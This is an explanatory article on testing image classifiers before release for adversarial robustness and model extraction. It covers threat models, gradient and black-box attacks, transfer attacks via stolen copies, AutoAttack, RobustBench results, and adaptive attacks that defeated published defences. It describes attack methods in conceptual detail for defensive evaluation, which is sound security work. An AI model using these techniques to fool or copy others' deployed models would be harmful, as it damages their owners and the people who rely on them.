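# Adversarial robustness and model extraction tests before a machine learning model is released

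## What the two tests are and when they are run

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than hand-written rules. To make a model that recognises road signs, for example, a developer runs a training procedure that adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model's parameters, until the model's answers fit a collection of labelled photographs. This works well for inputs that resemble the training examples, but it gives no assurance about inputs that somebody has altered on purpose to cause a mistake. The model is also worth stealing because its parameters cost money to produce, and an outsider may be able to reconstruct its behaviour by sending it enough questions.

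An adversarial robustness test measures how easily someone can make a model fail by choosing its inputs. A model extraction test measures how easily an outsider can copy the model's behaviour or parameters through the interface that serves it. Developers can run both security tests before the model goes into service, while a bad result can still change the decision to release it.

### Promotion and release gates

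Engineers use "promotion" to mean moving a version of a model from development or staging (a rehearsal environment) into live service, where it handles real users' requests. In the documentation for Snowflake, a data platform, promotion is a single command that makes a new version the default once it has "cleared the quality bar". MLflow's *Model registry & deployment* describes a more formal process, with named stages, an approval step between them, and a record of who approved each move and when.

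A release gate is a check whose result can stop or delay a model's promotion. Google Cloud's *MLOps*, a guide to running machine learning systems, gives a typical set. After training, the team measures the model's predictive quality on held-back data, compares the new version with the one in service, looks for segments of the data where quality drops (one region's customers, say), and confirms that the model works with the serving infrastructure. The new version then goes through a trial with live users, often on a small share of the traffic, before it takes over. None of the four offline checks involves an attacker. The guide mentions security testing only as something the engineering team might have in its own deployment set-up, so a model could pass every listed check and still fail on an input that someone had tampered with.

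The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary, but it distinguishes requirements ("shall") from recommendations ("should"). It requires developers to test every model they release as part of a security assessment, and it requires the organisation that deploys the model to test it before deployment, with the developer's support. It only recommends the check against copying, in which developers evaluate outputs to make sure that users cannot reverse engineer the non-public parts of the model. The code doesn't specify which attacks to run or what score to reach in either case. The government meant the code to feed into an international standard, and in January 2026 the European standards body ETSI (2026) announced one, EN 304 223, which sets baseline security requirements across the life of an AI system.

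A pass applies only to the version of the model that was tested. Google Cloud says a model in service may be retrained on a daily, weekly or monthly schedule, when new data arrives, when performance drops, or when users start sending different kinds of input. Each retraining produces new parameters, and an attack that failed against the old ones may work against the new. Some changes matter even if the parameters stay the same. If an interface that used to return only a label starts to return the model's confidence as well, anyone trying to copy the model learns more from each query. The UK code requires developers and operators to address the security risks that arise whenever they add or change a setting, at any stage.

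How long a team can spend testing each version depends on how often it releases one. Teams that do everything by hand deploy a new version only a couple of times a year, according to Google Cloud, so they could spend weeks attacking each one. A team that retrains every night needs an automated test, or a rule about which changes are material enough to require a full test.

### One classifier, two tests

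In an invented example, a company offers an image classifier over an interface. Customers send it a picture and get back a label. The classifier labels 940 of 1,000 test images correctly, an accuracy of 94%.

For the robustness test, the tester starts from the same 1,000 images and searches for an altered version of each that the classifier gets wrong. Such an altered image is called an adversarial example. The test limits how much an image can change, because otherwise the tester could swap in a different picture. This limit, called the perturbation budget and written ε, is the largest change allowed under a stated measure of distance. One common rule is that no pixel's brightness may change by more than ε. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after every attack in the test.

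This classifier's robust accuracy cannot exceed 94%, because it misclassifies 60 of the 1,000 images even without an attack. If the attacks succeed on 400 of the remaining 940, robust accuracy is 540 out of 1,000, or 54%. That figure is an upper bound on the model's real robustness at that budget, because an attack that nobody ran might have succeeded on some of the 540.

In the extraction test, the tester acts as a customer. They send pictures to the served model (the target) and train a second model (the copy) on its outputs. The query budget is the number of requests the test allows. The main result is fidelity, which is how closely the copy's outputs match the target's, including its errors. A perfect copy of the example classifier would make the same 60 mistakes.

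### Stating who the attacker is

A result such as 54% or a fidelity score means little until the tester describes the attacker it refers to. This description, called the threat model, covers what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The most widely usable scheme for writing one is the taxonomy of attacks on AI systems in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

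Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers' goals by what the attack damages. An attack on availability stops other people from using the system. An attack on integrity makes the system produce wrong answers that suit the attacker, as adversarial examples do. An attack on privacy leaks restricted information. They class model extraction as a privacy attack, even though copying a road-sign classifier need not expose anyone's personal data, because the field uses "privacy" to include what traditional computer security calls confidentiality. For generative models, which produce text or images, they add a fourth goal, which is to get round the owner's restrictions on use.

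Their list of capabilities includes control over the training data, the labels, the source code or the model itself. It also includes the two lesser capabilities that matter most here, which are altering the finished model's inputs and sending it queries.

Testers argue most about how much the attacker knows. An attacker with white-box access sees the model's parameters and, in the NIST definition, also knows the rest of the system. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. Gray-box access covers everything in between, such as knowing the model's architecture but not its parameters. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical and think white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions, but they still find white-box tests useful because they show how a system performs in the worst case.

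An extraction test has no white-box version worth running, since an attacker who already holds the parameters has nothing left to copy. For the example classifier, the two threat models might look like this:

| | Robustness test | Extraction test |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A wrong label for a given picture | A second model that gives the same answers |
| Capability | Alter the picture, within ε | Send pictures, within the query budget |
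| Knowledge | Anything from labels only to full parameters | Labels, perhaps the architecture or similar training images |
| Main result | Robust accuracy | Fidelity |

Neither test covers three related attacks. In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training examples, so the damage is done before there is a finished model to test. In data reconstruction, the attacker recovers the content of training records. In membership inference, the attacker works out whether a particular record, such as one patient's file, was in the training set. Reconstruction and membership inference are easy to confuse with extraction because they can use the same query access, but they target the training data rather than the model. Differential privacy, which limits how much any single training record can influence what a model reveals, protects against both of these attacks but gives no guarantee against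 extraction, as Vassilev and colleagues point out.

### How researchers found adversarial examples

Work on deliberately misleading inputs is older than modern neural networks. Vassilev and colleagues trace it to a 1988 theoretical paper and 2004 studies of spam filters. Today's tests build on methods from 2013, when two groups independently found that they could search systematically for a damaging input.

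One group was interested in security software. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper that first appeared in 2013, considered classifiers that compute a score g(x) for a file x and call the file malicious if the score is above zero. Starting from a malicious file x₀, their attack looks for the version with the lowest score that stays within a set distance:

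minimise g(x), subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ d_max

Here d measures how much the file has changed, and d_max is the limit on that change, now called the perturbation budget. The search uses the gradient to move in the direction in which the score falls fastest. The group ran it for an attacker with perfect knowledge of the classifier and for one with limited knowledge, who has to train a substitute on similar data and attack that. They reported that detectors of malicious PDF files were easy to evade. They also saw that a budget has to suit the kind of input being attacked, because adding content to a PDF was feasible but removing it was not, and a limit on distance alone doesn't capture that difference.

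Biggio and colleagues proposed all this as a test. A designer could raise d_max and the attacker's knowledge step by step, see how each candidate model degraded, and use the results to help choose between them. The idea of attacking your own model before release therefore dates from the same time as the modern attacks.

The other group was studying image recognition. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change r that would make a network f give an image x some chosen wrong label l:

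minimise ‖r‖₂, subject to f(x + r) = l

where ‖r‖₂ is the ordinary straight-line length of the change, taken over all pixels, and the altered image has to remain a valid image. They could not solve this exactly and used an approximation. It was good enough. For every image they tried, on every network they studied, they found a change that was hard to see and that produced an error. They named the results adversarial examples.

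Their comparison with random noise shows why a release gate needs an actual attack. On handwritten digits, with brightness running from 0 to 1, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times as strong, left the digits hardly readable, yet the model still classified 51% of them correctly. A developer who tests a model only on noisy images will therefore learn very little about how it performs under a deliberate attack.

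### Why copying and attacking belong together

Szegedy and colleagues also noticed that adversarial examples made for one network often fooled a different one, even one trained on different data. Researchers call this transfer. Early results varied widely. Among six digit classifiers, examples made for one caused error rates of 2% to 87% in another, depending on the pair.

Even if transfer is patchy, it suggests a way round black-box access. An attacker who cannot see the target's parameters could build a copy whose parameters they can see, prepare adversarial examples on it, and send only the finished examples to the target. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) tested this on real services in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. They had the online service MetaMind train a digit classifier for their own account, so that nobody else's model was at risk, and then attacked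 it using only the labels it returned. About the same time, Tramèr and others showed that attackers could copy commercial services' models from their outputs. Papernot and colleagues added the use of the copy to prepare attacks.

The MetaMind classifier was about 95% accurate on ordinary digits but misclassified 84.24% of the altered ones. In similar experiments, models hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96.19% and 88.94% of the altered inputs. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that those two experiments needed label queries for only 800 inputs.

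The two MetaMind copies were poor, with accuracies of 81% and 67%. The target still misclassified 78.72% of the adversarial examples prepared on the weaker copy, which began from 100 digits that the researchers had drawn on a laptop trackpad. Across their experiments, Papernot and colleagues found no strong correlation between a copy's accuracy and how well its examples transferred. Even if no tester can build a copy good enough to compete with the product before release, an attacker could still fool the product using a much worse one.

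There are reasons not to read too much into the percentages. Digits are among the simplest images in the field, and the highest MetaMind figures came at a budget of 0.3 on the 0-to-1 brightness scale. That is a large change, though the researchers judged that people could still read the altered images. At the same budget, the rate for traffic signs was between 64% and 69%. Adversarial examples also transfer less often when the attacker wants one particular wrong answer. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), a survey, cites a large study by Liu and colleagues in which such examples rarely kept their intended label on a second model. It is easier to get a stop sign misread as anything else than as a speed limit. The distinction disappears when there are only two labels, as in a malware detector.

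Still, the basic link has held up well enough for Vassilev and colleagues to describe extraction as often "a step toward other attacks". Because of this link, each test result affects how to read the other. If the example classifier does well only against black-box attackers, its safety depends partly on its parameters staying secret, and the extraction test gives some idea of how long they would. If it also does well against white-box attackers, a stolen copy is less useful for finding inputs that fool the classifier, though the theft could still lose the company money.

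The robustness test would still be necessary if extraction were stopped, because attackers can prepare adversarial examples without a copy of the target. Some prepare them on a group of models that they trained without querying the target. Others search for them by querying the target directly, and recent methods of this kind typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues.

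### Where people disagree

Hardly anyone disputes these definitions, but researchers disagree about what counts as a proper test and what passing it shows. Many favour a fixed suite of standard attacks because it lets them compare models. Critics reply that a defence can be tuned to survive a known suite, and that only an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the particular defence, is a real test. Others distrust all attack-based tests, because failing to find an adversarial example does not show that none exists. They want proofs instead, and report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs for which the model's output is proved correct under every change within the budget.

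Security engineers tend to have a different complaint, which is that a score for the model alone may be a poor measure of how well the whole system resists attack, since real attackers also face input filters, usage limits and sometimes human reviewers. People also disagree about how best to prevent copying. Some want to alter the model's answers so that they make poor training material, while others would rather monitor how customers use the interface and cut off those who appear to be copying.

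## Standard attack suites as the measure of robustness

The usual way to measure adversarial robustness is to run the same public set of attacks, with the same settings, on every model. For image classifiers, that set is AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released in 2020. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, uses AutoAttack to test its entries, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as the standard tool.

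### The case for a fixed suite

Before AutoAttack, researchers who proposed a defence usually chose the attacks that tested it and had to set them up by hand. A badly set up attack makes a defence look stronger than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that even papers that tried to follow the field's testing guidelines could make this mistake, which they blamed on the lack of a procedure that worked without adjustment for each new defence. A fixed suite takes these decisions away from researchers who have an interest in the result.

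A standard attack suite also makes models comparable. If one team reports 58% against a weak attack and another reports 53% against a strong one, nobody can tell which model is more robust.

For a release gate, the most useful property is probably repeatability. A team that runs the same attacks at the same budget on the same images can see whether robust accuracy has fallen since the last version. A fall from 55% to 45% suggests that a change in training or image processing has done some damage, and the team can act on that even if it doesn't trust either figure in absolute terms. (A fall of a point or so may be chance.)

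Testing small models takes little computing time. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) needed about six hours on one graphics processor to train each of their small classifiers and about 20 minutes to test it with the main attack in AutoAttack. Larger models need more computing because each adversarial example takes dozens of passes through the network. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used only a quarter of the test images to save computing power, which gave scores about half a point above the leaderboard's. Teams that retrain every night may want a quicker check first. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports a screening step about 30 times faster than the full test, using a score that ranked ten models much as AutoAttack did (a rank correlation of 0.82).

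### Budgets and distances

To define the two most common distances, write δ for the change to an image, with one entry δᵢ for each brightness value:

L-infinity: ‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|

L2: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …)

An L-infinity budget limits how far any single value may move, while an L2 budget limits the total length of the change. Most published results use CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes such as "frog" and "truck". Each photograph is 32 pixels square with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values. Image files store brightness in levels from 0 to 255, so the standard L-infinity budget for CIFAR-10, 8/255, allows every value to move by up to 8 levels.

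The standard L2 budget is 0.5, on a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1. An attacker could use all of it to move a single value by half the full range, which the L-infinity budget forbids. The L-infinity budget does allow moving all 3,072 values by 8 levels, a change with an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. Because each budget allows changes that the other forbids, a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

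With the budget fixed, the quantity that the test tries to measure is the worst-case loss:

ρ(θ) = average over (x, y) of [ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

Here f_θ is the model with parameters θ, x is an image, y is its correct label, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. If L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, ρ(θ) is the model's true error rate under attack. Because nobody can try every δ, an attack can only give a lower bound on that maximum, which is why some researchers want proofs instead.

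Robust accuracy depends heavily on ε. Amini and colleagues attacked two versions of the same small network on CIFAR-10 at a range of L-infinity budgets. One was trained normally and the other with adversarial training, a defence explained below.

| Budget | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no attack) | 94.36% | 84.59% |
| 1/255 | 49.09% | 81.10% |
| 2/255 | 4.86% | 77.72% |
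| 4/255 | 0.0% | 68.88% |
| 8/255 | 0.0% | 49.12% |

The ordinary network performs better than the other one when there is no attack, but an attack that changes brightness by two levels is enough to ruin its performance.

### What gradient attacks search for

An attacker with white-box access can compute the gradient of the loss, which shows how a small change to each brightness value would raise or lower the loss. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method, which computes the gradient once and moves every value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. This would be the best attack available if the loss changed linearly across the whole budget, but in real networks the loss usually curves.

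Madry and others (2017) used projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many smaller steps instead of one. It recomputes the gradient after each step and moves the image back within the budget whenever a step exceeds it. It can also start from a random point within the budget. Like the one-step method, PGD searches for the highest loss within the budget, but it can follow the loss surface as it curves.

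A one-step attack on its own can be a misleading test. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) found that some models scored higher on adversarial examples than on unaltered images, an effect they call label leaking. The attack used the correct label to construct each example, and the models had learned during training to recognise the traces this left.

A poorly chosen step size can make a fragile model look robust to PGD. Running the attack for longer doesn't necessarily help, because the loss tends to level off after a few steps, as Croce and Hein found.

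The loss can also hide a model's weakness. The usual choice is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. If the model is extremely confident, p is so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. Researchers call this gradient masking, because adversarial examples exist but the gradient doesn't lead to them. Croce and Hein showed it on a published CIFAR-10 model by dividing all its internal scores by a constant, which made PGD far more effective without changing any of the model's decisions.

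### Adversarial training

Adversarial training, the defence that researchers test most often, uses these same attacks during training. The developer attacks each batch of images and then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images, rather than on the originals as in ordinary training. In the formula above, the attack approximates the maximum over δ, and training adjusts θ to minimise ρ(θ).

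Goodfellow and others introduced adversarial training with their one-step attack, and Madry and others made it much stronger by using PGD. When Croce and Hein compared dozens of defences, nearly all of the most robust ones were variations on adversarial training. Several defences reported to be more robust than the Madry model turned out to be much weaker.

Adversarial training improves robustness, but it takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training, according to estimates cited in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024). Wang, Li and colleagues reduced the computing time by doing most of the training on small images with a one-step attack, then finishing with a short period on full-size images with a stronger attack.

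It also lowers accuracy on unaltered images, by almost ten points in the table above. Papers on robustness seldom show this loss, because they compare robust models with one another. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. The average loss was 7.9 points for the 41 CIFAR-10 models (at the L-infinity budget) that Bunzel could match to a published figure for exactly the same network with ordinary training. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the average loss was 8.5 points. He took the ordinary figures from papers and model collections rather than training the networks himself, so differences in training method may account for some of the gap. The gap is still large enough to affect a release decision. Bunzel suggests that a business might accept a loss of 2 points as insurance but find a model unusable after a loss of 10.

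### Attacks that don't need the parameters

Black-box attacks differ mainly in what the attacker gets back from the model. A score-based attack needs the model's numerical scores or probabilities. Square Attack, the best-known example, tries random changes within the budget and keeps those that bring the model closer to a mistake. It does not estimate a gradient.

In a label-only attack, the attacker sees only the model's final label. This is much less informative, because most small changes to an image leave the label the same. Many published methods therefore start from an image that the model already gets wrong and move it gradually towards the original, checking that the label stays wrong. The tester then checks whether the closest image found is within the budget.

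In a transfer attack, the attacker only needs some other model on which to search for adversarial examples. Papernot and colleagues, for instance, used rough copies of commercial classifiers. Kurakin and colleagues found that examples from one-step attacks transfer somewhat better than those from many-step attacks. A tester who tries only the strongest white-box examples on a second model may therefore underestimate the risk from transfer.

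Score-based attacks are useful even in a white-box test because they can expose gradient masking. An attacker with full access can do everything an outsider can, so if an attack without gradients finds more adversarial examples, the gradient search must have failed. Croce and Hein found a clear case in a CIFAR-10 model with 79.28% accuracy on unaltered images. Two gradient attacks reduced its accuracy to 39.99% and 32.34%, and a third caused no errors. The score-based Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%.

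### How AutoAttack works

AutoAttack combines four attacks, chosen because they tend to fail on different models.

| Attack | Uses | Searches for | Fixed effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | Gradients | The highest loss within the budget | 100 steps |
| APGD with the DLR loss | Gradients | A particular wrong label, within the budget | 100 steps for each of nine labels |
| FAB | Gradients | The smallest change that produces a particular wrong label | 100 steps for each of nine labels |
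| Square Attack | Scores | Any wrong label, by random search within the budget | 5,000 queries |

APGD is a version of PGD that sets its own step size, so users don't have to choose one for each model. It starts with large steps to explore the whole permitted region and checks its progress at fixed intervals. If the loss is not rising often enough, it halves the step size and restarts from the best point so far.

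The second attack replaces cross-entropy with the difference of logits ratio, or DLR. (Logits are the raw scores that the model computes before turning them into probabilities.) In its basic form it is

DLR = −(z_y − the highest score among the wrong labels) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where z_y is the correct label's score, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. Multiplying every score by 1,000 changes the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so a model can't hide behind inflated confidence. On the model whose scores Croce and Hein had rescaled, APGD with cross-entropy left 79.67% of images correct, while the targeted DLR version left 41.16%.

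The remaining settings are the same for every model, dataset and distance. The suite counts an image as a failure if any of the four attacks succeeds on it, which usually gives a lower robust accuracy than the best single attack.

Suppose a tester runs three attacks on the invented classifier from the previous section, which labels 940 of 1,000 unaltered images correctly. The classifier still labels 610 images correctly under the first attack, 580 under the second, and 600 under the third. It labels only 550 correctly under all three, so robust accuracy is 55.0%. Reporting the average of the three results, or the 58.0% from the strongest attack, would overstate robustness because the attacks succeed on partly different images. The combined attack success rate is 390 of the 940 images that were correct to begin with, or 41.5%. To calculate these figures, the tester needs a result for every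 image, not just a total for each attack.

The same thing happens with real models. On one CIFAR-10 classifier in Croce and Hein's study, the four attacks separately left 59.09%, 33.61%, 31.19% and 64.22% of images correctly classified. Together they left 29.35%, compared with the 58.6% reported in the paper that introduced the model.

### What re-testing found

Croce and Hein ran the suite on 49 published models that give the same answer every time they see the same image. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one of them. It was more than 10 points lower for 13 models and more than 30 points lower for eight. One classifier of handwritten digits fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. For the one exception, the suite's figure was 0.03 points higher than the reported one, which came from a version of PGD that needed far more computation and was restarted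 180 times. All nine results for models with random elements were below the published figures, seven of them by more than 10 points.

Some of the original papers used only part of the test set, so small differences may not mean much, but the large ones are hard to dispute. A high robustness figure depends on trusting the person who ran the attack, but a lower one doesn't, because anyone can check that an altered image is within the budget and that the model gets it wrong.

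The results also show why one attack isn't enough. On at least one model, accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy was 89 points higher than under the best attack. The largest gap was 70 points for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and just under 12 for the DLR attack. Croce and Hein proposed their combination, AutoAttack, as the minimum test for a new defence and did not claim that it was the ultimate attack. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) uses a program to decide how to combine the same attacks.

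### RobustBench and the best current results

RobustBench began as a leaderboard for AutoAttack results, intended to show which of the field's thousands of papers described real progress. Its organisers argue that attacks tailored to each defence are valuable but slow, and cannot be standardised. They think a standard suite estimates robustness accurately in most cases, as long as the benchmark restricts which models may enter. Among other models, RobustBench excludes those that answer at random or run an optimisation procedure during each prediction, since both techniques can defeat gradient attacks without making the model more robust.

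The leaderboard shows each model's robustness under AutoAttack and the lowest robustness known from any attack. The organisers invite outside researchers to submit tailored attacks, especially where AutoAttack flags its result as a possible overestimate of robustness. They also publish many of the models and software that runs the evaluation in a few lines of code.

Bunzel recorded the leading models in July 2026. The last column is the best accuracy he found for any ordinary model on the same images.

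| Images | Budget | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | L-infinity, 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | L-infinity, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

All four leaders use the method of Amini and colleagues, which adds filters between the layers of a model that has already had adversarial training. When an internal value is close to its average, the filter replaces it with the average. This removes small variations that the model hardly uses but an attacker can exploit. On CIFAR-10, the method raised the previous leader's robust accuracy by 1.57 points and barely lowered its clean accuracy.

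The filters also mask gradients, as Amini and colleagues acknowledge, so some of the gain might come from hindering the attacks. In their tests on a small network, the filters improved robustness by a similar amount against Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, and an attack they designed around the filters reduced the gain from 2.3 points to 2.0. This is somewhat reassuring, but they didn't report the same check on the record-setting large models, and other defences have passed a standard suite and then failed against a better-designed attack.

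A leaderboard can also lack good models because nobody has submitted them. On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues reported 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same budget of 4/255, almost nine points above the listed leader. They trained a network with about a billion parameters on about a billion web images, and followed RobustBench's procedure by testing on 5,000 images.

### The 2024 scaling study and what has improved since

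In 2024 it was reasonable to ask whether bigger models and more data would simply solve the problem, as they had solved so many others in machine learning. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained hundreds of CIFAR-10 models of different sizes on different amounts of artificially generated images. They then fitted formulas that predict the loss under attack. For training images of perfect quality, the main one is

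L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other symbols are constants estimated from the results. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and E remains.

The formulas indicated that the leading model at the time was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A model less than a third of its size, trained with the same computing power, beat it by about a point. The largest model in the study reached 73.71% robust accuracy, a record at the time by about three points, and 93.68% clean accuracy.

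The long-term prediction was that robust accuracy would level off at about 90% regardless of computing power. Even reaching human performance would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 graphics processors of the time.

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that the test itself partly caused the ceiling. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 reviewed the 2,629 altered images that had fooled the best model and judged 727 of them invalid, because the attack had changed them so much that the original label no longer clearly applied. Some had become ambiguous, and others looked convincingly like a different animal or vehicle. Excluding the 727 images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. Four judges, three of them from the project, are too few to settle the exact number. But the finding undermines the assumption that a change of 8/255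 never alters what an image shows, and it means even a perfect classifier would score less than 100%.

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen slowly since then. The filters of Amini and colleagues took the same model from 73.71% to 75.28%. Clean accuracy has improved more. In 2025, *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, by Wu, Song and colleagues, reached 74.97% robust accuracy and 95.76% clean accuracy with a type of network that earlier researchers had thought unsuitable for such small images. Its model makes about a third fewer errors on unaltered images than the scaling study's best model. The leaderboard's best robust accuracy is still almost 15 points below the predicted ceiling.

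### What the suite leaves out

A leaderboard score describes one perturbation budget, and the ranking can change at another. In Amini and colleagues' results, with the filters at a fairly strong setting, the small network was more robust than the original at 8/255 (51.36% to 49.12%) but less robust at 1/255 (79.60% to 81.10%). A developer who expects only very slight alterations would choose the wrong version by looking only at the standard budget. Testing at several budgets and plotting the results avoids this but takes more computing time.

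A standard robustness score also covers only one distance measure. Across ten CIFAR-10 models, *Auto-ART* reports an average gap of 23.5 points between the usual single-distance result and the worst case over several distances. Some protection carries over from one distance to another. Wang and colleagues trained their models only against L-infinity changes, yet these models also beat earlier L-infinity-trained models on L2 attacks by about 14 points. However, no distance of this kind matches human judgement very well. Sliding a photograph sideways by one pixel can change many brightness values by far more than 8 levels, though nobody would notice.

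Most of the evidence concerns very small images. Of the 186 models that Bunzel took from RobustBench, 156 classify images 32 pixels square. The newest model dates from 2024, and the image datasets have stayed the same for years. A company with a road-sign classifier can run the same attacks on its own photographs, but it can't predict its score from the leaderboard. The suite also doesn't cover a sticker on a real sign or a misleading instruction to a language model.

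## Attacks adapted to the defence as the only real test

Researchers who specialise in breaking defences tend to see a fixed suite of attacks as a way to catch mistakes. They believe a robustness figure only after someone who understands the defence has tried hard to defeat it.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker builds after the developer has fully specified the defence, using knowledge of that defence and restricted only by the threat model. A developer who later changes the defence needs a new adaptive attack.

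### What a failed attack shows

Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on true robustness, because an attack that fails may simply have missed an adversarial example. To put this more exactly, let R(A) be the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly after every attack in a set A, and let R* be the share that it would classify correctly after every change the budget allows. Adding another attack b to the set can lower the score or leave it alone, but it can't raise it, so

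R* ≤ R(A with b added) ≤ R(A)

The test gives R(A) but doesn't show how far R* lies below it. One successful attack is enough to break a defence, so the developer has to show that no attack would succeed.

Suppose the invented image classifier from the previous sections rounds the brightness values in each picture to a coarser scale before classifying it. Under the standard attack suite, it still classified 550 of the 1,000 test images correctly. A tester who knows about the rounding then writes an attack that accounts for it, and the classifier gets only 410 right. Robust accuracy falls from 55.0% to 41.0%, and the attack success rate on the 940 images classified correctly before any attack rises from 41.5% to 56.4%. The model has not changed, so the suite's robust accuracy figure was at least 14 points too high, and the new one may be too high as well.

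In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) follow an old principle from cryptography and assume that the attacker knows how the system works. By that principle, a developer can't rely on outsiders not knowing about the rounding. The owner may keep a secret, such as an encryption key, only if it is easy to replace and outsiders can't work it out by querying the system. A model's parameters are a poor secret by this standard, because replacing them requires retraining the model, and extraction attacks try to recover them through queries.

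### How a defence can hide the gradient

Gradient masking is the main reason standard attacks overestimate robustness. The previous section described one form, in which a model is so confident that the computer rounds its gradient to zero. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a simpler case, in which the final scores of an undefended classifier are rounded very finely. This changes almost no labels, so the old adversarial examples still work. But a rounded score stays constant until it jumps to the next value, so its gradient is zero or undefined everywhere. A gradient attack therefore fails, even though the model is as easy to fool as before.

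Athalye and colleagues found three causes of masking in published defences. "Shattered gradients" come from a step that has no useful gradient, such as thermometer encoding, which turns each brightness value into a row of ones and zeros (0.66 becomes 1111110000). A small change in brightness usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient doesn't show the attacker which way to change the image. "Stochastic gradients" come from randomness. If a defence resizes every image at random, the gradient for one size may be misleading for the next. "Vanishing or exploding gradients" come from very long computations. If a defence runs an image through a second network many times to clean it, the gradient becomes too small or too large to use.

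An attacker who knows why a defence makes the gradient unhelpful can often work around the problem. Depending on the cause, Athalye and colleagues replaced the troublesome step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, averaged the gradient over many random choices, or reformulated the search to avoid the long computation.

### The 2018 re-evaluation

Athalye and colleagues tried these methods on nine defences that ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, had accepted for 2018. The papers claimed white-box robustness for all nine defences without a mathematical proof. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients. The new attacks broke six of those seven completely and the other partly, under the threat models in the original papers.

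| Defence | Images | Reported accuracy under attack | After the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Cleaning images with a generative model | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Rebuilding images from clean patches, and similar changes | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |

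The random resizing defence's designers had considered an attack that covered more of the random choices, but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". The defence that cleans images of handwritten digits was only partly broken, and still classified 55% of them correctly.

Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training made the model less robust. The combination gives 30% accuracy under attack, compared with about 50% for adversarial training alone at the same perturbation budget. This is probably because the model was trained against an attack that the encoding had weakened, so it never learned to handle stronger adversarial examples.

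The two remaining defences were both forms of adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the claims for either, though one defence had claimed only 16% accuracy. Because they examined every paper at the conference that met their criteria, seven out of nine is a fair measure of how unreliable such claims were at the time.

### The 2020 re-evaluation

Researchers took the criticism seriously. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks went from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then examined thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences, almost all of which had come with adaptive tests, and got past every one. These are some of the results for CIFAR-10:

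| Defence | Reported robust accuracy | After the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping only the largest values in each layer, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Combining many classifiers through an error-correcting code | 57% | under 5% |
| Training a group of models to disagree in their errors | 48.4% | 0% |
| Averaging over blends with other images | about 57% | 43.9% |
| A separate adversarially trained detector for each class | 55% | 37% |

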